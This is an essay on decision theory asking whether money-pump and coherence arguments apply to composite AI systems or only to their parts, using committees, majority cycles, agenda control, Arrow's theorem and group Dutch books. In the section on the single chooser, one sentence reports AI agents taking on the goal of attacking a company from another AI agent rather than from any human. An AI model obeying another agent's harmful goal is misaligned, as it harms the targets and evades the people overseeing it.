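# Do coherence arguments bind a whole AI system or only its parts?

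## What do coherence arguments prove, and who is assumed to be choosing?

Coherence arguments belong to decision theory, the study of how agents choose. They start from the claim that an agent whose preferences break certain rules may accept a series of trades that leaves it with a loss it could have avoided. Writers on AI risk use this to predict that capable AI systems will avoid such losses and so will be coherent, meaning they will choose as if maximising the expected value of one fixed utility function, a numerical score for how much the agent wants each outcome.

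The prediction assumes a single chooser, and many systems do not obviously have one. A composite system consists of parts that an observer can each describe as having its own preferences (much of the literature calls these parts "subagents"). Committees and households are composite, and a group of AI agents working on one task may be too. Whether coherence arguments bind such a system as a whole, or only its parts, depends on what the arguments prove and about whom. This is easiest to see in a case with only one person.

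### A professor and three contracts

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a professor negotiating a job in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the better title costs him only $500 in salary. But he prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference matters more to him than the title. He starts with A and pays the dean $20 to switch to C, another $20 to switch to B, and another $20 to return to A. He ends up with his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

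Each trade looks fine by itself, but the professor judges every offer as though it were the only one he will ever get. Suppose instead that he knows the whole sequence in advance. Gustafsson requires this of any serious argument of this kind, because losing money to someone who knows more than you is no sign of irrationality. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the swaps from A to C and from C to B are free and only the swap from B back to A costs $20. The professor can then reason backwards. If he held B, he would pay the $20 to get A, so accepting B means ending up with A minus $20. He likes C better than that, so if he held C, he would refuse B. Accepting C therefore means keeping C, which he prefers to A. He swaps once and pays nothing, so the simple pump fails against anyone who looks ahead.

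Gustafsson responds by putting the payment first. In his Upfront Money Pump, the professor again starts with A. The dean announces three successive offers, and the professor can accept at most one. The first is to pay $20 and keep A, the second is to swap A for B, and the third is to swap A for C. If he refuses all three, he keeps A and all his money.

He reasons backwards again. At the last offer he would take C, because he prefers it to A. Refusing B therefore means getting C, and he prefers B to C, so he would take B. Refusing to pay therefore means getting B, and he prefers A to B by more than $20, so he pays. He foresaw every step and nobody tricked him, yet he has paid for a contract that was already his.

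The order of the offers also lets the Upfront pump rely on a weaker assumption about the victim. Another repair of the simple pump, in which the exploiter repeats offers that the victim turns down, also works against a victim who reasons backward, but it needs the strong assumption that he would still trust his own rationality at points he could reach only by choosing irrationally. In the Upfront pump, every choice that backward reasoning recommends ends the game, so the professor only has to trust his rationality at points he can reach without having chosen irrationally. If his cycle of preferences survives small changes in money, the exploiter can use a longer version of the pump to get more than $1,000,000 from him for the same contract.

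Gustafsson accepts that paying the $20 is quite sensible, given what the professor knows about himself. He criticizes the professor's preferences, which prevent the professor from carrying out the plan of refusing everything.

The professor could resolve to refuse every offer and stick to it. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and Gustafsson rejects six versions of it. His main objection is that when the last offer comes, the professor still prefers C to A, and an old resolution gives him no reason to pass C up. If the resolution does bind the professor, then binding himself was an extra option that the description of the problem left out, and the exploiter can charge so much for it that he will not buy it. This reply is harder to apply to composite systems. Their parts may be able to make commitments, which are agreements about future choices that they cannot later break, and whether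 they can depends on how the system works. A money pump that leaves out this option may not describe the system in question.

### Four axioms

A cycle is only one way of being incoherent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit one utility function exactly when they satisfy four axioms. The preferences range over lotteries, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. In plain words:

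- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still does after someone mixes the same chance of some third thing into both. Gustafsson's example of a violation is a person who would rather have $1 million for certain than a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but would rather have a one-in-three chance of $3 million than a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The later pair of lotteries is just the earlier pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each.
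- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that the slightest chance of it settles every choice. Someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but who will not accept any risk of death, however tiny, for the extra candy bar, violates this axiom.

If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a function u such that the agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y exactly when X has the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum over its outcomes o of p(o) × u(o), where p(o) is the probability of o. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, illustrates the arithmetic with a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails, which has an expected value of £3. The calculation for expected utility is the same, with utilities in place of pounds.

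Completeness is probably the axiom that matters most for composite systems. It requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them, which rules out preferential gaps. If an agent is indifferent between an apple and an orange, any small improvement breaks the tie, so it prefers an apple plus a penny to the orange. If it has a preferential gap between them, it prefers the apple plus a penny to the apple alone but still has no preference between either of those and the orange. An agent that has to choose will end up with one of the fruits in both cases, so its choice doesn't show that its preferences are complete.

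A trader might try to exploit a gap in an agent's preferences by offering it an orange for its apple, and then the apple minus a penny for the orange. The agent's preferences allow both swaps, and an agent that makes both has lost a penny for nothing. But its preferences don't require either one, and it may well stop at the orange, in which case the trader has only swapped an orange for an apple.

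Gustafsson therefore builds a longer scheme, the Precaution Money Pump, which makes four offers in a row to an agent holding the apple: (1) pay one penny, keep the apple and leave; (2) pay two pennies, keep the apple and leave; (3) take the orange and leave; (4) take the orange minus a penny. An agent that refuses all four keeps the apple for free. At the fourth offer, the agent might go either way because of the gap. Refusing the third offer therefore risks ending up with the orange minus a penny and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to the plain orange, so a cautious agent takes the orange. The second offer is then a choice between the apple minus two pennies and the orange, and the agent might again go either way because of the gap. Refusing the first offer therefore risks paying two pennies and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to paying one, so the cautious agent pays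 the penny.

The argument for Completeness is more delicate than the one against cycles, because it needs a principle of precaution and an agent that ignores, at each point, whatever it turned down earlier. The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that an AI system must ignore its earlier refusals, since it could follow a rule against taking anything worse than what it has already refused. Bales suspects that the argument succeeds for modelling AI behaviour, but he leaves the matter open.

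The dispute over Completeness matters because Gustafsson's arguments for full Transitivity and for the version of Independence that the theorem needs both take Completeness as established, though his argument against cycles does not. There is no proper money pump for Continuity. The nearest thing is an agent who will pay a fixed sum, say a penny, to remove any risk of some bad outcome, however small. An exploiter can collect the penny while giving up almost nothing, but the agent still gets a slightly lower risk, so its loss is not guaranteed. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation and doubts that advanced AI would necessarily avoid it.

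### Theorem, pump and prediction

People often conflate three things. A representation theorem, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, is a mathematical result showing that preferences with a certain structure fit a utility function. It involves no trades or losses. A money-pump argument is a philosophical argument, usually for the conclusion that a rational agent must satisfy some axiom, and one can reject its premises, such as the premise that past refusals are irrelevant. The claim that capable AI systems will be coherent is a forecast about machines that engineers have not yet built.

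The forecast has had influential advocates, and Bales traces it to the AI researchers Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky begins his Arbital essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* by asking why an artificial intelligence should care that expected utility is popular among academics. Money pumps are supposed to supply a reason.

Bales identifies three premises in the reasoning. The first is that agents who violate any of the axioms are exploitable. The second is that advanced AI will not be exploitable, because developers will work hard to make it competent and exploitable systems are less competent. If both hold, the theorem implies that advanced AI will behave as if maximising expected utility. The third premise is that knowing this would help predict what the system will do; otherwise the conclusion has little practical use. Bales finds the first premise unsupported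 because of the Continuity axiom. Harris, who summarised the paper for the Global Priorities Institute, reports that Bales rejects the other two as well.

Thornley's complaint, from 2023, is more basic. AI safety writers had often said that, according to "coherence theorems", agents that don't fit a utility function are liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley went through the theorems they usually cite and found that none of them shows this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Bolker and Jeffrey are representation theorems, not results about dominated strategies. Cox's theorem concerns degrees of belief. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem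 comes closest. It shows that a policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possibility a probability above zero. But it assumes complete and transitive preferences, which are half of what the argument was meant to prove.

Thornley's critics replied that no single theorem has to do everything. A money pump can exploit cyclic preferences, the exploiter can complete a pump with any pair of goods the agent cannot rank, and the Complete Class Theorem can then be applied to whatever preferences remain. Thornley answered that the pump against cycles does not establish Transitivity. In Gustafsson's example, a coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. These preferences are not transitive, even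 though they contain no cycle of strict preference. Thornley's rule is meant to stop the exploiter from using goods the agent cannot rank.

Part of this dispute is about the word "theorem", but the critics seem right that a theorem and a money pump together can prove what neither proves alone. Thornley also seems right that the argument then depends on the money pumps, whose premises are debatable. One critic offered a small theorem to make the point. If an agent has a price for moving from any state of the world to any other, and no circuit of moves earns an outsider money, then its prices cannot run in a cycle. The critic acknowledged that this assumes the agent has a price for every move and that the prices do not change with time. The theorem also assumes a single list of prices.

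### The single chooser

Gustafsson's central premise is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what you could have kept for free. Here "you" is a single agent who owns the thing, accepts the trades and pays. That is uncontroversial for one professor, but for a composite system it amounts to four assumptions, and different systems violate different ones.

- One preference relation governs every choice. Gustafsson writes a single ranking under each decision problem and applies it throughout. A committee has a ranking of a sort, at least on Bales's reading, in which preferences are just dispositions to choose: put two options to the vote and one will win. But members with orderly rankings do not guarantee an orderly ranking for the committee. Where every part must consent, the whole may have no preference at all between some options, though each part has one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty,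 Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) reaches a similar view of agents with several competing utilities, for which it gives up Completeness. It also objects that the preference data used to train AI systems generally forces people to pick one of two options and never lets them answer that the two are incomparable.
- There is one store of resources. The professor's three payments add up to $60 because they come out of one pocket. Parts with a common purse, like a couple with a joint account, are in much the same position, since one part's bad trade costs them all. A set of AI agents with separate budgets is not. If money moves from one budget to another, it is unclear that "the system" has lost anything.
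- One party makes every trade and bears every loss. Companies break this daily: the purchasing department signs and the shareholders pay. Foresight gets harder too. The professor only has to predict himself, whereas a part that moves early has to predict other parts, whose preferences it may not know and whose good sense it may have no reason to trust.
- Preferences stay fixed while the trades go on. A system in which control passes from part to part breaks this even if no part ever changes its mind. So does a system whose parts pick up goals from one another. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, notes that in the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took on the goal of attacking the site from another AI agent and not from any human.

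Redescribing the outcomes can easily rescue coherence in all these cases. A system that pays to end up where it started might value the trip, and with fine enough descriptions any behaviour fits some utility function. Gustafsson blocks this for individuals by treating two outcomes as the same whenever it would be irrational to care about the difference. This rule is harder to apply to a group, because its members may reasonably care whether they agreed to an outcome or had it forced on them.

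Pressure against exploitation could affect a composite system in three ways. The professor can illustrate all three if we imagine that he is made up of a part that wants prestige and a part that wants salary.

Losing $20 at a time might make the whole system coherent, if its two parts respond by agreeing on a rate at which titles exchange for dollars and applying it to every later contract. On Gustafsson's view, an agent that has to change its preferences to escape a money pump had irrational preferences to begin with, so he would say here that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments".

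The pressure to avoid losses might make only the parts of a system coherent. If two parts each have their own money, each has reason to stop its own losses, but no one has reason to make their joint choices fit a single ranking.

The whole might also stay incoherent and still do well enough. For example, if each part can block a swap, the pair may have no fixed rate for trading titles against dollars and still turn the dean down, because completing the cycle requires the prestige part to approve the move from A to C.

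## Can a majority vote among coherent parts be exploited?

A system that decides by majority lacks the protection of a veto, because two of three parts can approve a trade that the third opposes.

Suppose three parts must choose among options x, y and z. From best to worst, part 1 ranks them x, y, z, part 2 ranks them y, z, x, and part 3 ranks them z, x, y. Each part is coherent by itself. But parts 1 and 3 prefer x to y, parts 1 and 2 prefer y to z, and parts 2 and 3 prefer z to x, so the majority's preferences are circular, like the professor's. Political scientists call this a majority cycle, or Condorcet's paradox. According to Game Theory 101's *Condorcet’s Paradox and Social Preferences*, the Marquis de Condorcet was the first to point it out.

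### A committee that pays to stand still

Each part scores 2 when the committee holds its favourite option, 1 for its second choice and 0 for its last, and a fee of 0.1 lowers its score by 0.1. The committee starts with x. A trader offers it z, then y, then x again, and charges every part 0.1 for each trade, including the part that voted against that trade.

| Trade | Parts in favour | Part 1's score | Part 2's score | Part 3's score |
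|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with x | | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Swap x for z | 2 and 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Swap z for y | 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| Swap y for x | 1 and 3 | 1.7 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

Every trade passes two to one. Each part gains 0.9 from each of the two trades it votes for and loses 2.1 on the one it votes against. After one round the committee holds x again, each part is 0.3 worse off, and the trader can start over. Every part would have been better off if the committee had refused all three trades, so the committee has followed a dominated strategy even though none of its members has cyclic preferences.

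An exploiter can also profit without leading the committee through a full cycle, by choosing the order of the votes. Suppose the committee votes on two options and then votes between the winner and the third. If x meets y first, x wins and then loses to z. If y meets z first, y wins and then loses to x. If x meets z first, z wins and then loses to y. The option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can pick any of the three without changing anyone's vote.

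The agenda setter can do more damage with a fourth option, w, a slightly spoiled version of y that every part ranks immediately below y. The committee starts with y. It votes for x over y, then for z over x, and then for w over z, because parts 1 and 2 rank w above z. It ends up with w, although all three parts would rather have kept y.

### How often do majorities cycle?

A part can rank three options in six ways, so three parts can have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. Twelve of these produce a majority cycle. If every combination were equally likely, a cycle would occur about 5.6% of the time. The figure approaches 8.8% as the number of parts grows, and rises further with more options.

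Majority voting produces no cycles if all voters place the options in the same order from left to right and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. The favourite of the voter in the middle then beats every other option. Real voters do not rank options at random, and this kind of pattern is probably the main reason cycles seem to be uncommon in large elections, though they do occur. The preferences of a composite system's parts may not fit this pattern, particularly if its designer gave them different jobs.

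These estimates also take the options as given, whereas an exploiter may be able to invent new ones. Suppose three business partners want to choose a site for a shared warehouse. A's premises are in the middle of a town, B's are 10 km to the east of A's, and C's are 10 km to the north of A's. Each partner wants the warehouse as close as possible. The current plan puts it 3 km east and 3 km north of A, which is a sensible compromise. Someone then proposes four changes:

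1. B and C vote to move the site to 6.9 km east and 6.9 km north.
2. A and B vote to move it to 6.9 km east and 6.8 km south.
3. A and C vote to move it to 6.8 km west and 6.8 km south.
4. B and C vote to move it to 16.7 km east and 16.7 km north.

A started 4.2 km from the warehouse and is now 23.6 km away. B and C each started 7.6 km away and are now 18.0 km away. The proposer draws a line through the premises of two partners and reflects the current site across it. The mirror image is as far from each of the two as the current site is, so a site slightly short of the mirror image is nearer to both, and they vote for it. The proposer then does the same with a different pair.

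McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that this works in general for voters who prefer whatever is closest to their favourite point. Unless there is a point that no majority would vote to leave, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to almost any continuous preferences, provided that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. He wrote that agendas can arrive at "virtually any point in the alternative space, even Pareto dominated points", meaning points for which there is an alternative that every voter prefers.

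In the exceptional case, voting does make the whole coherent. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) set out the condition in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*. An unbeatable point exists only if it lies on every line that has no more than half of the voters' favourite points on either side. If the three partners' premises lay along one straight road, the middle partner's premises would be such a point. A majority would then prefer whichever of two sites was closer to it, so the committee would choose exactly as the middle partner would alone. If any one partner's premises were even slightly off the road, there would be no unbeatable point.

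### From the theorem to real agendas

McKelvey's theorem shows that a path exists, but not that someone could lead a real committee along it. Feld and colleagues list several reasons to doubt this.

The setter has to know every voter's preferences, and the voters have to support tiny improvements. In the four warehouse votes, no partner saves more than 130 metres from a move he supports, so partners who required a saving of at least half a kilometre would have rejected all four proposals. The setter also needs voters who don't anticipate later proposals, and he must be allowed to put as many proposals to the vote as he likes.

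The number of proposals depends on how far the voters are from having an unbeatable point. Feld and colleagues measure this by the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches all the lines described above. For three voters, it is the circle inscribed in the triangle of their favourite points. In the warehouse example, its radius is about 2.9 km. If the yolk is small, an agenda that leads away from the centre has to be very long or make very large jumps. Voting moves the outcome towards the centre much more easily than away from it. The last warehouse vote moves the site 33 km, which real partners would probably question.

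Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club whose members had to vote on the size and make-up of its fleet of aircraft. They drew up the agenda to favor the fleet they wanted, and the club chose it. One meeting can't show what the club would have chosen under another agenda, so they also ran experiments. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they concluded that within some range of circumstances a person can control a group's decision by controlling only its agenda, although they did not know how wide that range was. Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978) designed an experiment that made discussion easier and still found that the agenda was a predominant influence on the outcome.

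Committees seem to choose much more predictably when nobody controls the agenda. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, Fiorina and Plott (1978) asked five-member committees to choose a point on a two-dimensional grid and paid each member according to where the point lay. They kept the amounts private, made side deals difficult, and varied the size of the payments and whether members could talk. When there was a point that no majority would leave (the "core"), it predicted the committees' choices better than any rival theory did. When there was none, the choices were still less scattered than some of the theory had suggested.

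The rules still mattered a good deal. In 17 of the first 40 committees, some proposal beat at least five alternatives but did not become the final decision. Two earlier researchers had ended their experiments as soon as a proposal had beaten five alternatives. Under that rule, those 17 committees would have reached different decisions, assuming their members behaved the same way.

Later, McKelvey and Ordeshook (1981), in *Experiments on the Core*, presented evidence that the existence of a core does not by itself determine what committees choose. Sauermann (2016), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, reused two of Fiorina and Plott's sets of preferences but had each committee decide repeatedly. The committees drifted away from the core as the experiment went on, and the absence of a core again had no noticeable effect.

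These results seem compatible if cycles do little harm until someone with a purpose controls the order of the votes. Money-pump arguments assume such a person, so the agenda experiments are closer to the case at issue here. However, no committee in these experiments had to pay for every change, as it would in a money pump, so it remains unclear how many rounds people would pay for before they noticed.

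### What foresight buys

The committee can defend itself by looking ahead. Suppose the trader announces the offers of z, y and x in advance, and every part knows the others' rankings. If the committee held y at the last vote, parts 1 and 3 would approve the swap to x. Accepting y at the second offer would therefore leave the committee with x and three fees paid. Parts 2 and 3 would rather keep z with one fee paid, so they refuse y. The committee swaps x for z and stops there, with each part having paid 0.1. Part 1 is worse off, but parts 2 and 3 prefer z to x even after the fee.

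Foresight does not protect the committee from Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump, though. The trader makes three offers, and the committee can accept at most one: (1) pay 0.1 each and keep x; (2) swap x for y; (3) swap x for z. If it refuses all three, it keeps x for free. At the third offer, parts 2 and 3 would vote for z. Parts 1 and 2 prefer y to z, so they would vote for y at the second. Refusing the first offer thus means getting y. Parts 1 and 3 prefer x minus 0.1 to y, so they vote to pay. Every part predicts the others' votes correctly and votes in its own interest, yet all three pay to keep x, which the committee already had.

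An agenda setter can also decide which of three options in a cycle wins when the parts are far-sighted, though he needs a different order of votes than he would with short-sighted parts. Suppose x meets y and the winner meets z. Far-sighted parts know that x would lose to z and that y would beat z, so the first vote is a choice between z and y. Part 1 votes for y, even though it prefers x, and y wins. If x enters last, z wins, and if y enters last, x wins.

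Foresight does protect the committee from some of the worst results. Feld and colleagues report a theorem by Shepsle and Weingast about agendas that the setter announces in full in advance and in which the winner of each vote faces the next option. Option A covers option B if A beats B, beats everything B beats, and at least ties everything B ties. Under these agendas, far-sighted voters never end up with an option that the status quo covers. In the example with four options, y covers w, so a far-sighted committee that starts with y cannot end up with w.

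This theorem doesn't apply to the Upfront pump, which uses a different procedure. *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller 2015) distinguishes amendment agendas, which are usual in Anglo-American legislatures, from successive agendas, which are more common in continental Europe. Under a successive agenda, members vote on one option at a time and stop as soon as one passes. The trader's three offers have this form, so members never vote directly between "pay and keep x" and "keep x".

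Looking ahead also leads committee members to vote dishonestly. *Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen 2021) shows why this matters for groups that vote on what is true. Suppose three members vote on whether p is true, whether p implies q, and whether q is true. A accepts all three claims, B accepts only the first, and C accepts only the second. The majority therefore accepts p and that p implies q, but rejects q. This group can be exploited too. If it will pay 70 cents for any bet that pays a dollar when the majority's view is right, a bookmaker can sell it one bet on each of its three views for a total of $2.10. The three views cannot all be right, so the group gets back at most $2.

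The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit would let such a group overrule its members. It could, for example, vote only on the first two claims and then accept q because it follows from them. List and Pettit think groups that correct themselves this way are agents in their own right. Moen replies that members will vote strategically. B, who believes p but rejects q, can keep the group from accepting q by pretending to reject p. Moen concludes that we can only make sense of the group's views by looking at its members. If he is right, the parts can be coherent agents without the group being one, at least in groups like this one.

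### Rejected options and the status quo

Suppose instead that an option that has lost a vote can never come back. In the original pump, the committee gives up x for z and z for y, then stops because x is no longer available. Each part has lost 0.2 in fees, and the trader gets nothing more unless he can pass off a slightly altered x as a new option. This rule does not stop the Upfront pump, because z has not lost any vote when it comes up.

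A stricter rule, similar to Thornley's proposal for AI systems, does prevent the exploitation. The committee never takes an option that a majority ranks below something it has already turned down. Once it has refused y, it cannot take z, so it can keep x without paying by refusing every offer, and it does so.

If a majority can suspend the rule, parts 2 and 3 will suspend it at the last offer, because both prefer z to x. The parts will foresee this and pay at the start. So the rule works only as a commitment, perhaps one written into the committee's founding documents or into software that its members cannot change. Even then the committee isn't coherent, because its choice between x and z depends on whether it has already refused y, and no fixed ranking of x, y and z would produce that pattern.

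Many legislatures have a simpler protection. Anglo-American procedure normally requires the status quo to enter the voting last, and Feld and colleagues point out that the setter then cannot pass any option that does not beat the status quo. He can do no better than to choose his favourite among the options that do beat it and have the committee vote between that option and the status quo. This stops both the Upfront pump and the agenda that led from y to w. But the protection lasts for only one meeting. If the committee adopts z today, z is the status quo tomorrow, y can beat it, and x can beat y at the meeting after that. A trader who charges 0.1 each time can run the whole pump in three meetings if the members consider only the current meeting when they vote.

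The parts could also require a minimum gain before they vote for a change. Each part gains 0.9 from the trades it supports, so a threshold of 1 would stop the pump. But the parts would then also reject a gift worth 0.5 to each of them.

### Supermajorities

If a trader takes a committee through a cycle of k options and collects a fee, every part ends up worse off. No part can have gained from all k trades, so each part opposes at least one. Average support for the trades is therefore at most (k − 1)/k of the parts, and at least one trade has no more support than that. A committee that requires more than (k − 1)/k of its votes for any change will reject that trade, which stops the money pump.

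Requiring more than two-thirds of the votes prevents cycles among three options, and in a committee of three that means unanimity. The trader can exploit any threshold short of unanimity with a long enough cycle. If five parts rank five options in rotation, each trade passes four to one. Only requiring every part's consent stops money pumps of every length, and that gives each part a veto again.

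Moen reports the same formula for groups that vote on k connected claims, and adds that List and Pettit dismiss the solution because such a group would often fail to reach any view. A supermajority rule is also less fair to the options, because it favours whatever the committee already has, however it came to have it. Miller explains that May proved in 1952 that, for two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, avoids deadlock except in exact ties, and never counts a vote against the option it supports. A milder version requires a simple majority in each of two chambers. Bottom, Eavey and colleagues note in *The Institutional Effect on Majority Rule Instability* that this makes a core more likely to exist.

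Supermajority rules stop the losses by leaving many questions undecided. If three parts must agree unanimously to trade, they will not swap x for z or z for x, even if z is slightly improved. This is a preferential gap, so the group violates Completeness even though each part satisfies it.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved that there are severe limits on how any voting rule, not just majority vote, can combine the parts' rankings into one ranking for the whole. Suppose there are three or more options, and a rule produces a complete and transitive group ranking from any set of individual rankings. Suppose also that the group prefers one option to another whenever every member does, and that its ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two. Then the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that there is one member whose strict preferences always become the group's.

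Arrow's rule must handle any disagreement, but the parts of a real system might disagree about less. Jackson and Yariv (2012), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, studied a much narrower disagreement, in which members value a shared stream of consumption the same way and differ only in patience. The three payment plans below show how this can produce a cycle. One part cares only about the first year, one halves the value of a payment for each year it has to wait, and one does not mind waiting.

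| Plan | Payments in years 1, 2 and 3 | Value to the part that cares only about year 1 | Value to the part that halves | Value to the part that does not mind waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 12, 0 | 1 | 7 | 13 |
| Q | 0, 9, 6 | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| R | 2, 0, 12 | 2 | 5 | 14 |

One majority prefers P to Q, another prefers Q to R, and a third prefers R to P. Jackson and Yariv proved that any voting rule that never lets one member overrule all the others is intransitive for some combinations of members' patience. The result covers simple majorities, weighted votes and supermajorities, although a supermajority rule may leave some pairs of options unranked instead of producing a cycle. They also found intransitive group choices in laboratory votes.

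The parts can avoid Arrow's difficulty by reporting how strongly they want each option and adding up the scores. In the first example, x, y and z each have a total of 3, so a trade that lowers every part's score by 0.1 lowers the total by 0.3. The committee refuses it, and the trader earns nothing. This committee is coherent, but its parts now have a reason to lie about their scores. If part 1 claims that x is worth 20 to it and the others report honestly, the committee will choose x every time.

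## When a group is exploited, who loses?

The committee lost money through its votes. Two people who never vote can also lose money to a trader if each is free to bet and they disagree about how likely something is.

### A couple with one bank account

Suppose a husband thinks there is a 70% chance of rain on Saturday and his wife thinks there is a 40% chance. A bookmaker charges the husband $6.50 for a bet that pays $10 if it rains. The husband thinks the bet is worth $7, so he expects to gain 50 cents. The bookmaker then buys an identical bet from the wife for $4.50. She expects to pay out $4 on average, so she also expects to gain 50 cents.

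| | Husband | Wife | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +$3.50 | −$5.50 | −$2 |
| No rain | −$6.50 | +$4.50 | −$2 |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. Here the bookmaker makes $2 whatever the weather, and he only has to know what each spouse thinks.

Neither spouse seems irrational. Each has consistent probabilities and took a bet that those probabilities favour. If they keep their money separately, one will end up ahead and the other behind, as happens whenever two people bet against each other. Their only mistake was to bet through a bookmaker. The wife could have sold the bet to her husband for $5.50, and each would have expected to gain $1.50.

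If the spouses have a joint account, it ends up $2 lower in every case, and both can see this in advance. They still disagree about whose bet was bad. The husband thinks his bet added 50 cents and his wife's cost them $2.50, because she sold something worth $7 for $4.50. She thinks hers added 50 cents and his cost them $2.50.

Seeing the loss coming doesn't prevent it if each spouse acts alone. The husband expects his own bet to add 50 cents whether or not his wife bets, and she expects the same of hers. So both bet, although both would prefer that neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each person does best by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. Prisoner's dilemmas usually arise because people want different things, but this couple both want more money in their account and differ only in what they believe.

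Betting with each other no longer helps, because the money would only move around inside the account. They need a rule about who may bet, or a single price at which either may bet, which they could set by averaging their two estimates. Hedden, in *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality*, argues that a group's beliefs should depend on the group's evidence and not on its members' beliefs. On that view, the couple should look at the forecast instead of averaging their estimates.

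### Three hats

A bookmaker can exploit the couple because something is wrong with their opinions, or at least with their trust in each other's. One of them may be too pessimistic about the weather, or they may have started from different assumptions. In *Four brides for twelve brothers*, Bovens (2006) credits the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz with suggesting, in a 2001 e-mail, an example of a group that has no such problem but that a bookmaker can still exploit.

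Bovens and Rabinowicz (2011), in *Bets on Hats*, describe three people who each put on a hat in the dark. A separate toss of a fair coin has decided whether each hat is black or white. When the lights go on, each person sees the other two hats but not her own. The three started with the same probabilities, reason well, and know this about each other. Their only goal is to increase the money in their common purse, but each decides on her own whether to bet.

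The bookmaker offers bets on the claim that the hats are not all the same colour. Six of the eight equally likely combinations of hats are mixed, so in the dark everyone gives the claim a probability of 3/4. A bet that pays $4 if the claim is true is therefore worth $3, and one of the three buys it at that price. When the lights go on, at least one person must see two matching hats. Her own hat is as likely to match them as not, so she now gives the claim a probability of 1/2 and values the bet at $2. If she sells the bookmaker one bet at that price, the two trades cancel out and the group has lost $1, even though the bookmaker knew nothing that they did not.

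Bovens and Rabinowicz first thought that this showed how rational people with a common goal could form an irrational group. They later concluded that the trap fails, because it depends on each person selling whenever the price matches her probability. Suppose Alice sees two matching hats. If the hats are mixed, the other two women each see one black hat and one white hat, so they know that the claim is true and will not sell. If Alice sells, the group receives $2 and pays out $4. If all three hats match, a sale gains the group $2, but the other two women also see matching hats and can sell without her. So if the others offer to sell whenever they see matching hats, Alice's offer changes the result only when the hats are mixed, and then the group loses $2. She expects the group to gain $1 from this second bet if she holds back, and nothing if she offers to sell.

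The others can reason this way too. If nobody sells, the group misses the chance to gain $2 when all three hats match, which makes Alice's reasoning look suspect. Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore treat the situation as a game and look for equilibria, sets of strategies in which no player has reason to change hers while the others keep theirs. "Everyone sells if she sees matching hats" is not an equilibrium. "Everyone always offers to sell" is one, but it breaks down if there is any chance that the others won't offer, since a woman who sees two different hats knows that selling loses money. "Nobody ever sells" remains an equilibrium even with that chance, and so does a strategy in which only one particular woman sells when she sees matching hats.

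Counting both of the bookmaker's bets, the group breaks even on average if nobody is prepared to sell. It also breaks even if only Alice is. She sees matching hats half the time, and the group then loses $1, but otherwise the hats are mixed and it gains $1. If two of them are prepared to sell, the group loses 50 cents on average, and if all three are, it loses $1 for certain. If the bookmaker raises his offer slightly, to $2.20, the group gains 10 cents on average with one seller, but a second would still do more harm than good.

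This defence depends on the three thinking about each other's choices. Parts that only compare a price with their own estimate would lose the $1 every time. If the women could talk after the lights went on, they would do even better, selling only when all three hats matched and gaining an average of 50 cents from the bookmaker.

The hats case also makes it harder to work out what a part believes from what it does. Alice thinks the claim is as likely as not, yet she turns down a bet at even odds. Bovens and Rabinowicz use this to argue against the view that a person's degree of belief is the rate at which she will bet.

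### Trusting what the others will think

The hats story came from a principle about a single person. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that you should trust your own future opinions. On the supposition that you will later give a claim a probability of at most 50%, you should now give it at most 50% too. He showed that a bookmaker can make a sure profit from someone who breaks this rule.

Bovens and Rabinowicz call the version for groups Group-Reflection. If a member thinks it possible that someone in the group will later give a claim a probability of at most k, then, supposing this happens, the member must now give the claim a probability of at most k. The three women break this rule. Each is certain that someone will soon give the claim a probability of 1/2, so the rule requires all of them to give it 1/2 or less while they are still in the dark, but the correct probability at that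 point is 3/4.

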